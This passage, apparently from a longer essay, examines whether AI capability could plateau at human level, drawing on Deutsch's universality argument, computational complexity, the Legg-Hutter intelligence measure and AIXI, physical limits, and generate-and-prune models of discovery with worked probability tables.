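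The trend towards general systems is meant to answer this objection. The main example was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, which ranked in the 89th percentile on programming questions from the competition site Codeforces and scored higher than people with doctorates on graduate-level questions in physics, biology and chemistry. But Shah and colleagues conceded that general systems were still well below human experts on many tasks. The clearly superhuman systems at that time were narrow, so a reader had to assume that the two trends would eventually produce systems that were both general and superhuman.

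AI has since moved well beyond those examples. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues listed results from frontier AI that included a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form a computer can check. AI systems had also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. Several of these results come from the developers' own reports. The results resemble the work of research groups and engineering teams more than answers to exam questions, so the objection about narrow tasks is less convincing than it was in 2025. However, they all come from mathematics and software, where a machine can check much of the work, so they are weaker evidence about other fields.

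The claim that there is no principled reason for a ceiling has the least support. Shah and colleagues call their evidence for it "somewhat anecdotal" because they looked for such a reason and found none, and they accept that one may exist. They also observe that many superhuman systems use very different methods from people, so human limits need not apply to them, and that capabilities have risen consistently with computation, which developers can continue to increase.

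Failing to find a barrier is weak evidence that none exists, unless the search would probably have found one. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that people who make extraordinary claims about AI must do more than show that the evidence does not rule those claims out. He disputes the claim that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, partly because returns to research diminish. He is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. His demand for evidence is less of a problem for the claim that AI will pass the best people by some margin, because that claim only requires that progress does not stop at one particular level.

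A limit unrelated to people would fall at human level only by coincidence, and the coincidence is smaller when the range of human ability is wider. In chess, that range covers most of the distance in Elo points from a beginner to the best program, so a program that stalled at a random point could easily have stalled within it. It would be much stranger for AI to stall at the level of the best people in many unrelated fields, unless people were the cause.

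One possible cause of this kind is the abstraction barrier, which the DeepMind researcher Alexander Lerchner formulated in 2026. Another is the difficulty of scoring work that is better than any person's, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. Neither is an established limit, but both are the kind of argument that Shah and colleagues looked for and did not find.

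## Universal minds and the theoretical upper limit of intelligence

Human level would be a ceiling in one sense if people could already think anything that any mind could think. The physicist David Deutsch argues that they can in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He expects artificial minds to exceed human ones only in speed and memory, and he thinks people could use the same technology to catch up. A mathematical theory of the best possible agent also gives intelligence an upper limit, which no real system can reach.

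### Deutsch's argument from universality

The argument has four steps:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory.
2. People are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation.
3. No kind of mind has a wider range than a universal one.
4. Minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory, and tools can supply both.

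A universal computer can run any program. All universal computers can imitate one another because they share a sufficient set of elementary operations. In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argues that the brain is a universal computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run. He also argues that no thought needs special hardware. If one part of the brain produced mathematical insight and someone was born without it, he says, a device that computed the same signals could replace the missing part.

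The second step is harder to defend, because a person can follow instructions without understanding them. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion of his book, quotes Deutsch's defense of it, which is a reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper always have. If no such help would work, he thinks Rees's claim amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural.

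This reply is open to question, since an explanation that only other minds could grasp would still be an explanation. One commenter in the discussion adds that people could not discover such a gap by looking for it, because the missing ideas would be ones they cannot think of. Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could prove his view wrong. He holds that anyone who calls a problem insoluble has to explain why. He also argues that even if the laws of physics included a function that no procedure could evaluate, physicists could write it down and study its properties.

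Deutsch holds the third step tentatively. He thinks other levels of universality are conceivable, but knows of no plausible argument for them. Because of the fourth step, he dismisses the worry that machines might one day be to people as people are to insects. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) writes that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence can, and that technology can equalise speed and memory.

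Patel tested the argument on differences among people. He cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level, unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said yes in principle, except where the brain is damaged, because he attributes the difference to "software" such as culture, interests and earlier learning. He guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a human intellect. But if an ape and a physicist have the same range in this sense, minds with the same range can differ enormously in what they do. Machines could therefore far outperform people even if Deutsch's argument is correct.

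It also applies only to machines that think creatively. In 2019, Deutsch did not think any existing AI system did so, and he expected that developers would have to stop training programs toward a testable objective. He has since said that he would accept a future GPT-8 as a general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*.

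### What computation costs

The weakest point in Deutsch's argument is the small role it gives to speed and memory. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the number of steps a computation takes often matters more than whether it is possible. He treats some differences in quantity as so vast that they amount to differences in kind, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

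A person and a computer can both perform a computation in Deutsch's sense even if only the computer would ever get the answer. Suppose the computation takes 10¹⁵ steps. A person doing one step a second with pencil and paper would need about 32 million years without a break, and with one slip in every million steps, would make about a billion mistakes. A computer doing 10¹⁵ steps a second would finish in one second.

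Deutsch accepts that time is a limit. He says that people could not solve many cases of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, within the age of the universe. He suggests that people use the faster computer themselves, which would give them the answer but not necessarily an understanding of it. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* objects that the understanding would then lie in the person and the tool together, but allows that people might come to understand anything if better hardware slowly became part of their minds. On this reading, Deutsch has shown that heavily modified people could keep up with machines, which is a much weaker claim than saying that unmodified people could.

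How much a machine gains from its speed depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. The table compares the person and the computer from the example after each has worked for a million seconds, or about 12 days.

| Steps for a problem of size n | Largest problem for the person | Largest problem for the computer |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 million | 10²¹ |
| n² | 1,000 | about 32 billion |
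| 2ⁿ | 19 | 69 |

Computer scientists generally call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as in the last row. Aaronson gives multiplication and factoring as examples. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps with the method taught in schools, while the fastest known way to split an n-digit number into its prime factors takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n. On tasks with efficient methods, a fast machine can do work that no unaided person could. On exponential tasks, even a 10¹⁵-fold advantage in speed makes little difference, and progress depends on finding a better method. Deutsch would say that people can learn any method a machine finds, but the machine would still have found it first.

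### Problems closed to human minds

Unlike Deutsch, the philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky hold that some problems are closed to human minds, a condition McGinn calls cognitive closure. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* suggests this may be because people cannot wipe and reload their brains. Innate structures, such as those Chomsky proposes for language, might therefore permanently limit which theories people can entertain.

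If the structure of the human brain prevents people from solving a problem, a machine with a different structure might still solve it, though the machine might fail at other problems that people can solve. Either way, the limit applies to people rather than to minds in general. It could hold AI at human level only if machines acquired the same limit by learning from human work.

Closure would also affect what people could do with a machine's results. In the discussion's example, a small child could learn the rules for manipulating logical symbols but would have no idea what they were for. An adult could not explain to that child what group theory implies for the physics of semiconductors. Similarly, people might be able to check each step of a machine's theory or test a prediction without understanding why the theory was true.

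Neither side of this dispute supports a ceiling on AI at human level. If Deutsch is right, machines can think the same things as people but far faster and with far more memory. If McGinn and Chomsky are right, machines may also be able to think things that people cannot.

### A formal measure of intelligence

An upper limit on intelligence requires a definition of it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this into a formula:

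Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action.
- E is the set of all environments with computable rules in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
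- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit in its description halves the weight.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards.

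In one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an agent that notices the bias and changes its guess will collect more. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, so one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

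There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. An agent that prefers the simpler pattern will do better on average if simpler environments count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights would then need another justification.

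The measure favors breadth. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a fairly long description. A crude learner that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

### The best possible agent

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It works as follows:

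1. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation and reward, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Hypotheses that predicted what happened gain weight, and those that ruled it out drop to zero.
3. It works out what could follow from each available action under every remaining hypothesis, including its own later choices, and averages the rewards by weight.
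4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, then returns to step 2.

AIXI explores without a separate instruction to do so. It tries an unfamiliar action when what it learns is likely to bring more reward later, and it stops exploring once it has learned enough.

AIXI is optimal because its decisions maximise the same weighted average over environments that defines universal intelligence, but other agents can do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Answering "Yes" wins the note in the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says it. An intelligent player who has learned the pattern dies, while a player who failed to notice it may survive. AIXI would lose in some environments of this kind.

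No computer can run AIXI, because K is incomputable. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that describes something requires knowing which shorter programs eventually stop and what they produce, and no general procedure can determine that. Even if K were computable, working out every possible future would take an infeasible amount of computation. The measure has the same problem, which is why Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

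Programs can approximate AIXI from below, and some are guaranteed to improve as they get more computation. Genewein and colleagues warn that the brute-force versions need resources that grow very rapidly for each steady gain in intelligence. They also note that AIXI is a method of learning, so a fair comparison would set it against a language model's design and training procedure, or set a trained model against an AIXI that has seen the same data. A specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually does better as the set broadens.

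### Why the limit does not show where people are

On this measure, any system that people build can only approximate the maximum score, and the size of the gap is unknown. All scores lie between 0 and 1 because the weights add up to no more than 1, but nobody can calculate AIXI's score or a person's. A typical adult might score nearly as high as AIXI or only a tiny fraction as high.

A person's position also depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. Legg and Hutter expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines, but it appears in an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can multiply an environment's weight by 1,024, and a difference of 100 bits by about 10³⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the measure depends on the choice of machine.

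A contrived reference machine shows the problem. Imagine an environment that gives a reward of ½ for the first press of a left-hand button, ¼ for the second, and so on, but gives nothing more once the agent presses any other button. Someone could build a reference machine that describes this environment in a single bit, which would give the environment half of the total weight. An agent that only ever presses left would then score at least ½, while a brilliant agent that started with the right-hand button would score at most ½. Nobody proposes using such a machine, but there is no agreed rule for choosing the correct one. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in this one.

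The formula also measures time in turns rather than seconds, so a program that runs a thousand times faster but chooses the same actions gets the same score. AIXI is therefore an upper bound on the quality of decisions, but not on their speed. In a scenario that Hutter described in 2012, summarised by Genewein and colleagues, digital minds live in a virtual world made entirely of computation and keep acquiring hardware to run more minds and richer simulations. As their world speeds up, the only change they notice may be that the physical world outside seems to slow down dramatically. An outside observer would see the minds speed up, but by Legg and Hutter's measure they would become more intelligent only if they also made better decisions, and they could never exceed AIXI's score.

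### Limits from physics, complexity and logic

Real systems face further limits. Genewein and colleagues name several from physics, complexity theory and logic, apart from the time that experiments take and the unpredictability of events, which affect what intelligence can achieve in the world. Four physical limits apply to any device that stores and processes information:

- Signals cannot travel faster than light.
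- Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.
- Bremermann's limit caps how fast a given mass can compute, at about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram.
- The Bekenstein bound caps how much information a region of a given size and energy can contain.

The table applies them to a brain-like device with a mass of 1.5 kilograms, a radius of 10 centimetres, a power supply of 20 watts and a temperature of 37°C. The estimates for the brain are based on Aaronson's round figure of 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and on the very rough assumption that each synapse handles ten one-bit events a second and stores at most a thousand bits.

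| Quantity | Physical limit | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed, in metres per second | 300 million | about 100 |
| Bits erased per second (Landauer) | 7 × 10²¹ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bits processed per second (Bremermann) | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bits stored (Bekenstein) | 4 × 10⁴² | 10¹⁷ |

The smallest gap in the table is for signal speed, a factor of about three million. Even if the brain erased a thousand times as many bits as the table assumes, it would still use several thousand times the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. Physics therefore places no barrier near the human brain's level of performance. But these are limits on hardware, and they don't show how much intelligence the best use of that hardware would produce.

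The limits from complexity theory apply to people as well as machines. The best known concerns P, the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP, the class whose solutions it can check efficiently, such as Sudoku puzzles. Nearly all specialists assume that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. The logician Kurt Gödel raised a version of the question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, asking how hard it is to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer could try every string up to that length, but for n = 1,000 there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the computer had tried them all.

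Gödel thought that if a fast general method existed, machines could replace mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. If no such method exists, there will be some problems that no superintelligence can solve. But Genewein and colleagues point out that these limits often describe the worst case, and approximate solutions often work well with much less computation. A machine could surpass every mathematician by finding better shortcuts, even if it also couldn't solve the worst cases.

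One limit from logic is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of formal rules can prove all the truths of mathematics and no falsehoods. Another is Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that such results limit machines but not people. They said that a computer that follows fixed rules cannot prove that its own rules are consistent, while a human mathematician can see that they are. If they are right, machines have a ceiling below human level in at least one ability.

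Aaronson finds the argument unconvincing because a computer does not have to reason by rules that are known to be sound. If it may make occasional mistakes, as people do, the theorem no longer applies. Mathematicians can be wrong about consistency too, as the logician Gottlob Frege was. Aaronson also asks us to suppose that two people never need to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A finite table could then list every possible conversation of that length, with a human reply at each point, and a computer could look up what to say. The table would not fit inside the observable universe, but its existence in principle shows that computability would not prevent a machine from talking like a person.

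Penrose has also proposed that consciousness may depend on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. That would undermine the first step of Deutsch's argument and the assumption that AIXI's hypotheses cover every physically possible world. Aaronson suggests that Penrose could more coherently argue that any program able to pass as human would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so nothing could do much better than the giant table. In 2011, Aaronson knew of no compelling evidence for this claim. Language models now hold long conversations using a tiny fraction of those resources, which makes the claim harder to believe, but they would have to pass as human under any questioning to refute it.

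## Discovery as generating candidates and discarding most of them

Checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than finding one, and several theories of creativity start from this difference. According to these theories, a mind discovers things by producing many candidate ideas and rejecting most of them. In this generate-and-prune model, the generator is the part of a mind or system that produces candidates, and the pruner is the part that rejects the bad ones. The search space is the set of all possible candidates for a problem. A verifier is an external check, such as a proof checker or an experiment, that settles whether a candidate is right.

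The model is simple enough to use for rough estimates of how much more a system could discover if it had slightly better ideas, judged them more accurately or made more attempts.

### From Poincaré to "Babble and Prune"

In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave the classic account of discovery by generating and discarding candidates. He had spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist, testing many combinations without success. One evening he drank black coffee and lay awake while ideas seemed to collide until pairs locked together. By morning he had established that such functions do exist. Some time later, as he stepped onto an omnibus, it struck him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once but still verified the result when he got home.

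Anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, and almost all of them are useless. For Poincaré, in *L’Invention Mathématique*, the inventor's skill therefore lies in choosing. He suggests that the choice happens in four steps:

1. Conscious work on the problem sets certain ideas in motion.
2. The unconscious mind combines them blindly and in great numbers.
3. A feeling for mathematical beauty lets only the harmonious combinations reach consciousness.
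4. Conscious work verifies the result and develops it.

As evidence for the third step, Poincaré noted that his sudden ideas were sometimes wrong, and that the wrong ones would almost always have been elegant if true. A filter that selected for elegance rather than truth would make this kind of mistake. He also thought that no machine could do such work, because mathematicians feel the rules for choosing ideas but can hardly state them. AlphaZero has since weakened that argument by learning to pick out promising moves using criteria that nobody wrote down.

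Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, developed this account in a 1945 book. MacTutor's *Jacques Hadamard's mathematician's mind* lists his four stages as preparation, incubation, illumination and verification. Hadamard rejected the bacteriologist Charles Nicolle's view that discovery is an accident. He replied that chance is the same for everyone, yet Nicolle found the cause of typhus and his nurses did not. Hadamard accepted that chance plays a part in forming combinations, but only as it does in artillery, where the gunner must still aim. He also quoted the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and one to choose, and who credited genius mainly to the one who chooses.

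Both mathematicians relied largely on introspection. Nobody has observed the unconscious mind forming and discarding combinations, and Poincaré himself called his views very hypothetical.

In 1960, the American psychologist Donald Campbell extended the idea to every way of gaining knowledge, under the name "blind variation and selective retention". The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton became its main advocate. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) explains that a blind search need not be random. Someone who tries every key on a ring in order is searching blindly, because they don't know which key will work. Simonton admits that he blurred this point when he called the theory Darwinian and equated blind variations with random ones. He also stretched the theory from single thoughts to whole publications, which led to his much-disputed "equal-odds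 rule", that the share of a person's works that succeed does not depend on how many they produce.

Simonton now defines the creativity of an idea, for the person who has it, as a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

creativity = originality × usefulness × surprise

Originality is 1 minus the probability that the idea comes to mind straight away. Surprise is 1 minus how much the person already knew about whether the idea would be useful. If an idea has a 10 per cent chance of coming to mind straight away, meets 90 per cent of the requirements and began as an informed hunch (prior knowledge of 0.5), its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. Solving an equation with the quadratic formula scores close to zero because the user knows in advance that it will work. So the creator of a highly creative idea has to test it. This follows from the definition rather than from experiments,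 and Simonton accepts that it can look like a tautology.

The online forum LessWrong describes a 2018 version, "Babble and Prune", as a metaphor from algorithm design. It adds two filters to the older accounts. A weak, local filter shapes the candidates as they form, and a strong, global filter then selects among them. When a writer is looking for the next word, the weak filter checks whether a word is the right part of speech and fits the context. The strong filter checks whether the writer believes the resulting sentence and whether the whole thought reads well. Someone whose strong filter is much better than their generator may end up with nothing to say, because every sentence they think of sounds bad to them.

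### How many candidates a discovery takes

Suppose each candidate independently has probability p of being right. A generator then needs 1/p candidates on average to find a right one. If p is one in a thousand, it needs a thousand on average, and about three thousand for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

For an insight with many parts, p can be very small. An insight might take 20 steps, with the thinker learning nothing until all 20 are in place. If the chance of guessing each step correctly is q, the chance of guessing them all is q²⁰.

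| Chance of guessing each step | Chance of guessing all 20 | Gain over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 in 27,351 | 38 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,253 | 837 |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | about 12,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | about 127,000 |

A generator that is 1.2 times as likely to get each step right is 38 times as likely to produce a whole twenty-step insight. The advantage grows with the number of steps, from 2.5-fold for five steps to about 83-million-fold for a hundred. But even the better generator would need more than 10²² candidates to find a hundred-step insight, so in practice both would fail.

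These gains depend on the difficulty being spread across the steps. If 19 of the 20 steps are certain and the other has a one-in-a-million chance, the whole insight still has a one-in-a-million chance, but a generator that is 1.2 times as good at the hard step succeeds only 1.2 times as often. Real problems probably fall between these extremes. Nobody has measured the step probabilities of a historic discovery, so the table illustrates how small advantages can multiply and doesn't predict what any particular system would gain.

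### How much the pruner matters

The table's figures also hold only if nobody can check an insight until it is complete. If a pruner can reliably tell after every b steps whether the work so far is right, the thinker keeps each correct block and repeats only the wrong ones. The average number of single-step guesses then falls from 20/q²⁰ to 20/qᵇ.

| When the pruner can check | Guesses needed at 50% | Guesses needed at 60% | Advantage of the better generator |
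|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 21 million | 547,000 | 38-fold |
| Every 10 steps | 20,480 | 3,308 | 6.2-fold |
| Every 5 steps | 640 | 257 | 2.5-fold |
| Every step | 40 | 33 | 1.2-fold |

A pruner that detects partial progress can make a hopeless search easy. It also removes most of the advantage of a better generator, so small differences in the quality of ideas matter most where people or machines must work for a long time without knowing whether they are on the right track.

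A pruner can also make mistakes. Suppose that one idea in a million is good, and that the pruner accepts every good idea but also accepts one bad idea in 1,000. Out of a million ideas, it accepts the good one and about 1,000 of the 999,999 bad ones. That is an impressive record of rejection, yet an idea that passes is still about 99.9 per cent likely to be bad. In general:

bad ideas accepted for each good one = (share of bad ideas × chance of accepting a bad idea) / (share of good ideas × chance of accepting a good idea)

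To cut the number of bad ideas accepted for each good one from 1,000 to one, the pruner would have to accept only one bad idea in a million. Making it stricter may not achieve this, because it may also reject more good ideas. If it rejects nine good ideas out of ten, the generator has to produce ten times as many candidates to get one good idea through. Improving the generator also helps. With the original pruner, raising the chance of success at each step from 50 to 60 per cent leaves about 27 bad ideas for each good one.

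How serious a problem 1,000 false leads are depends on how long each one takes to check. If a computer can check one per second, checking them all takes about 17 minutes. If each one needs a year-long experiment, the work would take 1,000 years of laboratory time. The same generator and pruner could therefore make rapid progress in mathematics and almost none in a science with slow experiments.

Using a weak filter before a strong one saves a lot of time. Suppose a quick judgement takes one second and a careful one takes an hour. Judging a million ideas carefully would take a million hours, or about 114 years. If the quick judgement first rejects all but the one good idea and 1,000 bad ones, both stages together take about 1,280 hours, or 53 days without a break. If the careful judgement then accepts only one bad idea in 1,000, about one bad idea survives alongside the good one. This works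 only if the two filters make different mistakes. If both are biased towards elegant ideas, as Poincaré's sense of beauty was, the second may accept the same elegant errors as the first.

### How much more capable a system would have to be

For the 20-step insight at 50 per cent per step, any one of these changes cuts the work or raises the chance of success about a thousandfold:

- making 1,000 times as many attempts
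- raising the chance of guessing each step from 50 to 71 per cent
- adding one reliable check at the halfway point

Making more attempts and raising the chance of getting each step right have different effects on harder problems. If each step has probability q of being right, a generator making N attempts can expect to find one insight of up to ln N / ln(1/q) steps. At 50 per cent per step, a million attempts are enough for about 20 steps, and a trillion are enough for only about 40. Raising the chance per step to 71 per cent also doubles the limit to about 40, with a million attempts.

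The easiest way to improve AI's chances of discovery is to make more attempts, because developers can run many copies of a system. But on long problems without intermediate checks, a million copies might achieve no more than one copy that is moderately better at each step. The million copies would have the advantage if they could test one another's partial results, because they would then be better at discarding bad candidates as well as making more attempts.

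This arithmetic is the same above human level as below it. If the best researcher has a 60 per cent chance at each step, a system with a 70 per cent chance is about 22 times as likely to produce the 20-step insight on a given attempt. The gain on any one problem is limited, because a system with a 100 per cent chance at each step always succeeds on its first attempt. That makes it about 27,000 times as likely as the researcher to succeed on a given attempt. A still better system could do better only on problems with more steps.

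The model doesn't account for how hard it is to raise the chance per step from 60 to 70 per cent. That might take a small change in training or an enormous increase in computation. Progress could therefore be slow even though each small improvement has a large effect, if each one is hard to achieve.

### The generator ceiling

Some AI systems follow the generate-and-prune model explicitly. In systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model generates candidates, a program scores them, and a search procedure selects which earlier attempts to show the model next. *Don't gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) divides such a system into four parts: a generator G, an assessor A that scores each candidate, a discovery mechanism M that runs the search, and a budget B.

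They define the generator ceiling as the highest score that the generator has any chance of reaching:

s*(G, A) = sup { s : for some context c, P(A(x) ≥ s given c) > 0 }

Here x is a candidate, and c is the context, meaning all the input the model receives before it produces x. "Sup" means the smallest number that no score in the set exceeds. The definition covers every possible context, including ones that only a perfect search procedure could put together, so no search procedure or budget can take the system past the generator ceiling. For example, if a generator can only write programs of up to 100 lines and the best solution needs 200, more attempts will not produce it.

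A particular search procedure may not find the contexts that bring out the generator's best work. The limit for the generator and the procedure together is the system ceiling, which is never higher than the generator ceiling. Ellis and Castro use these limits to work out what is holding a system back:

- If the target is above the generator ceiling, the system needs a different generator.
- If the target is above the system ceiling but within the generator's reach, it needs a different search procedure.
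- If the target is below both ceilings, it needs more attempts.
- If the assessor gives good and bad candidates the same score, it needs a more informative assessor.

Nobody can observe either ceiling directly. Ellis and Castro suggest comparing search procedures, because a system that scores the same under all of them is probably near its generator ceiling. They tested 12 generators and three procedures on three optimisation problems, in more than 760 runs of up to 60 attempts each.

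One problem was to pack irregular shapes into the smallest rectangle. Under the simplest procedure, Claude Opus 4.6 had a median score of 21.5, less than half that of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. A different procedure raised Claude's median by 46 points, so 21.5 was not the ceiling on what it could generate. GPT-OSS-20B stayed near 44 under all three procedures, as a system close to its ceiling would. However, several other generators also stopped improving near 44, which may mean that the problem has a local optimum there that is hard to escape.

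Another problem required a path through a grid that met several conditions. The models wrote more than 120,000 programs, many based on correct reasoning about part of the problem, and all scored zero. The assessor gave no partial credit, so a path that covered 90 per cent of the grid scored the same as one that covered none. This resembles the 20-step insight checked only at the end. Ellis and Castro recommend trying partial credit first, but have not tested whether it would be enough.

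A language model gives every possible text some positive probability, unless its settings exclude unlikely words. Taken literally, its generator ceiling is therefore the best score that any text of the permitted length could achieve, and random typing has the same ceiling. The limit that matters in practice is the best score the system can reach within a feasible number of attempts.

A generator ceiling also applies to only one generator at one time. A group of different models can reach anything that any of its members can reach. A model that learns during the search can raise its own ceiling, or lower it by concentrating too much on its early attempts. The definition does not refer to people, so it gives no reason to expect the ceiling to be at human level.

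### Why the candidates cannot be random

In *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs* (2024), the computer scientists Ventura and Brown argue that direct search cannot explain creativity because good candidates are too rare. Random typing can find short words. Of the 17,576 possible three-letter strings, 1,340 are English words, so a random string is a word 7.6 per cent of the time. But Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library contains every possible 410-page book, and Ventura and Brown estimate that the share made up entirely of English words is about 10⁻⁶⁵⁵⁹⁸⁰. Nearly all of those books are still nonsense.

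This rules out a generator that picks letters at random. Poincaré had already noted that if the unconscious mind made only a small part of the possible combinations, and made them at random, it would have little chance of including the good one. He answered that conscious work has already selected the ideas that go into the combinations. He compared ideas to atoms hooked to a wall and suggested that days of apparently fruitless effort unhook only those that seem relevant to the problem.

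The candidates that people consider mostly come from matching a new problem to familiar patterns. After the sleepless night, Poincaré deliberately modelled his new functions on the elliptic functions he already knew. Hadamard thought that Newton had reached universal gravitation through sustained logical thought, reasoning that if apples fall to Earth because all material bodies do, the moon must be falling too. Neither case required discarding many ideas, so generating and discarding candidates describes some discoveries better than others.

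Campbell accepted that people use such shortcuts, but argued that the shortcuts contain knowledge from earlier trial and error. They also leave some uncertainty that only a test can remove. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he had four combinations to choose from and knew that one would fit. Simonton treats this as partly informed search, with about a 25 per cent chance for each combination. Watson did not use the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's rules about the proportions of the bases, which would have narrowed the choice further.

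In the calculation, pattern matching raises the chance of guessing each step correctly. It also lets language models write coherent sentences without searching all of Borges's library. Ventura and Brown acknowledge this but conclude that language modelling is a "creative dead-end", because it learns to reproduce the patterns of its training text. The mathematical results that AI systems had produced by 2026 count against that prediction, although reinforcement learning and external checks may be partly responsible for them.

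When a generator learns from the candidates that pass, as AlphaZero's network did, its later output depends on the pruner. A good pruner then improves future candidates as well as selecting among current ones, but a pruner that rejects everything gives the generator nothing to learn from.

This defence limits what the model explains. If most of the intelligence is in the generator, "generate many ideas and reject the bad ones" explains little without an account of where good candidates come from. The model still shows how improving one part affects the whole, but it takes the quality of the generator as given.

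### Insights that change the search space

A more serious difficulty is that some insights replace the search space instead of selecting a candidate from it. In a well-known puzzle, two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the solver tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes that each cover two adjacent squares. No arrangement works, but someone testing them one by one would have to rule out an enormous number to be sure. The colours of the squares give a much shorter proof. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Testing arrangements faster would never produce this argument, because it is not one of the arrangements.

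Poincaré's idea on the omnibus was similar. He recognised that two sets of transformations were the same, which let him apply what mathematicians knew about non-Euclidean geometry to his new functions. In physics, *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) contrasts two responses to the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium thought to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald proposed that moving objects contract by just enough to hide the effect. Albert Einstein gave up the assumption that all observers share the same time, which changed the concepts physicists used to state the problem.

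The number of steps in this calculation depends on how someone represents the problem. If each step has a 50 per cent chance of success, a new representation that reduces a 20-step insight to three steps raises the overall chance from about one in a million to one in eight. That is about a 131,000-fold gain without any improvement in guessing each step. Either an AI system or a person could therefore outperform the other by finding better representations, even while being worse at every step.

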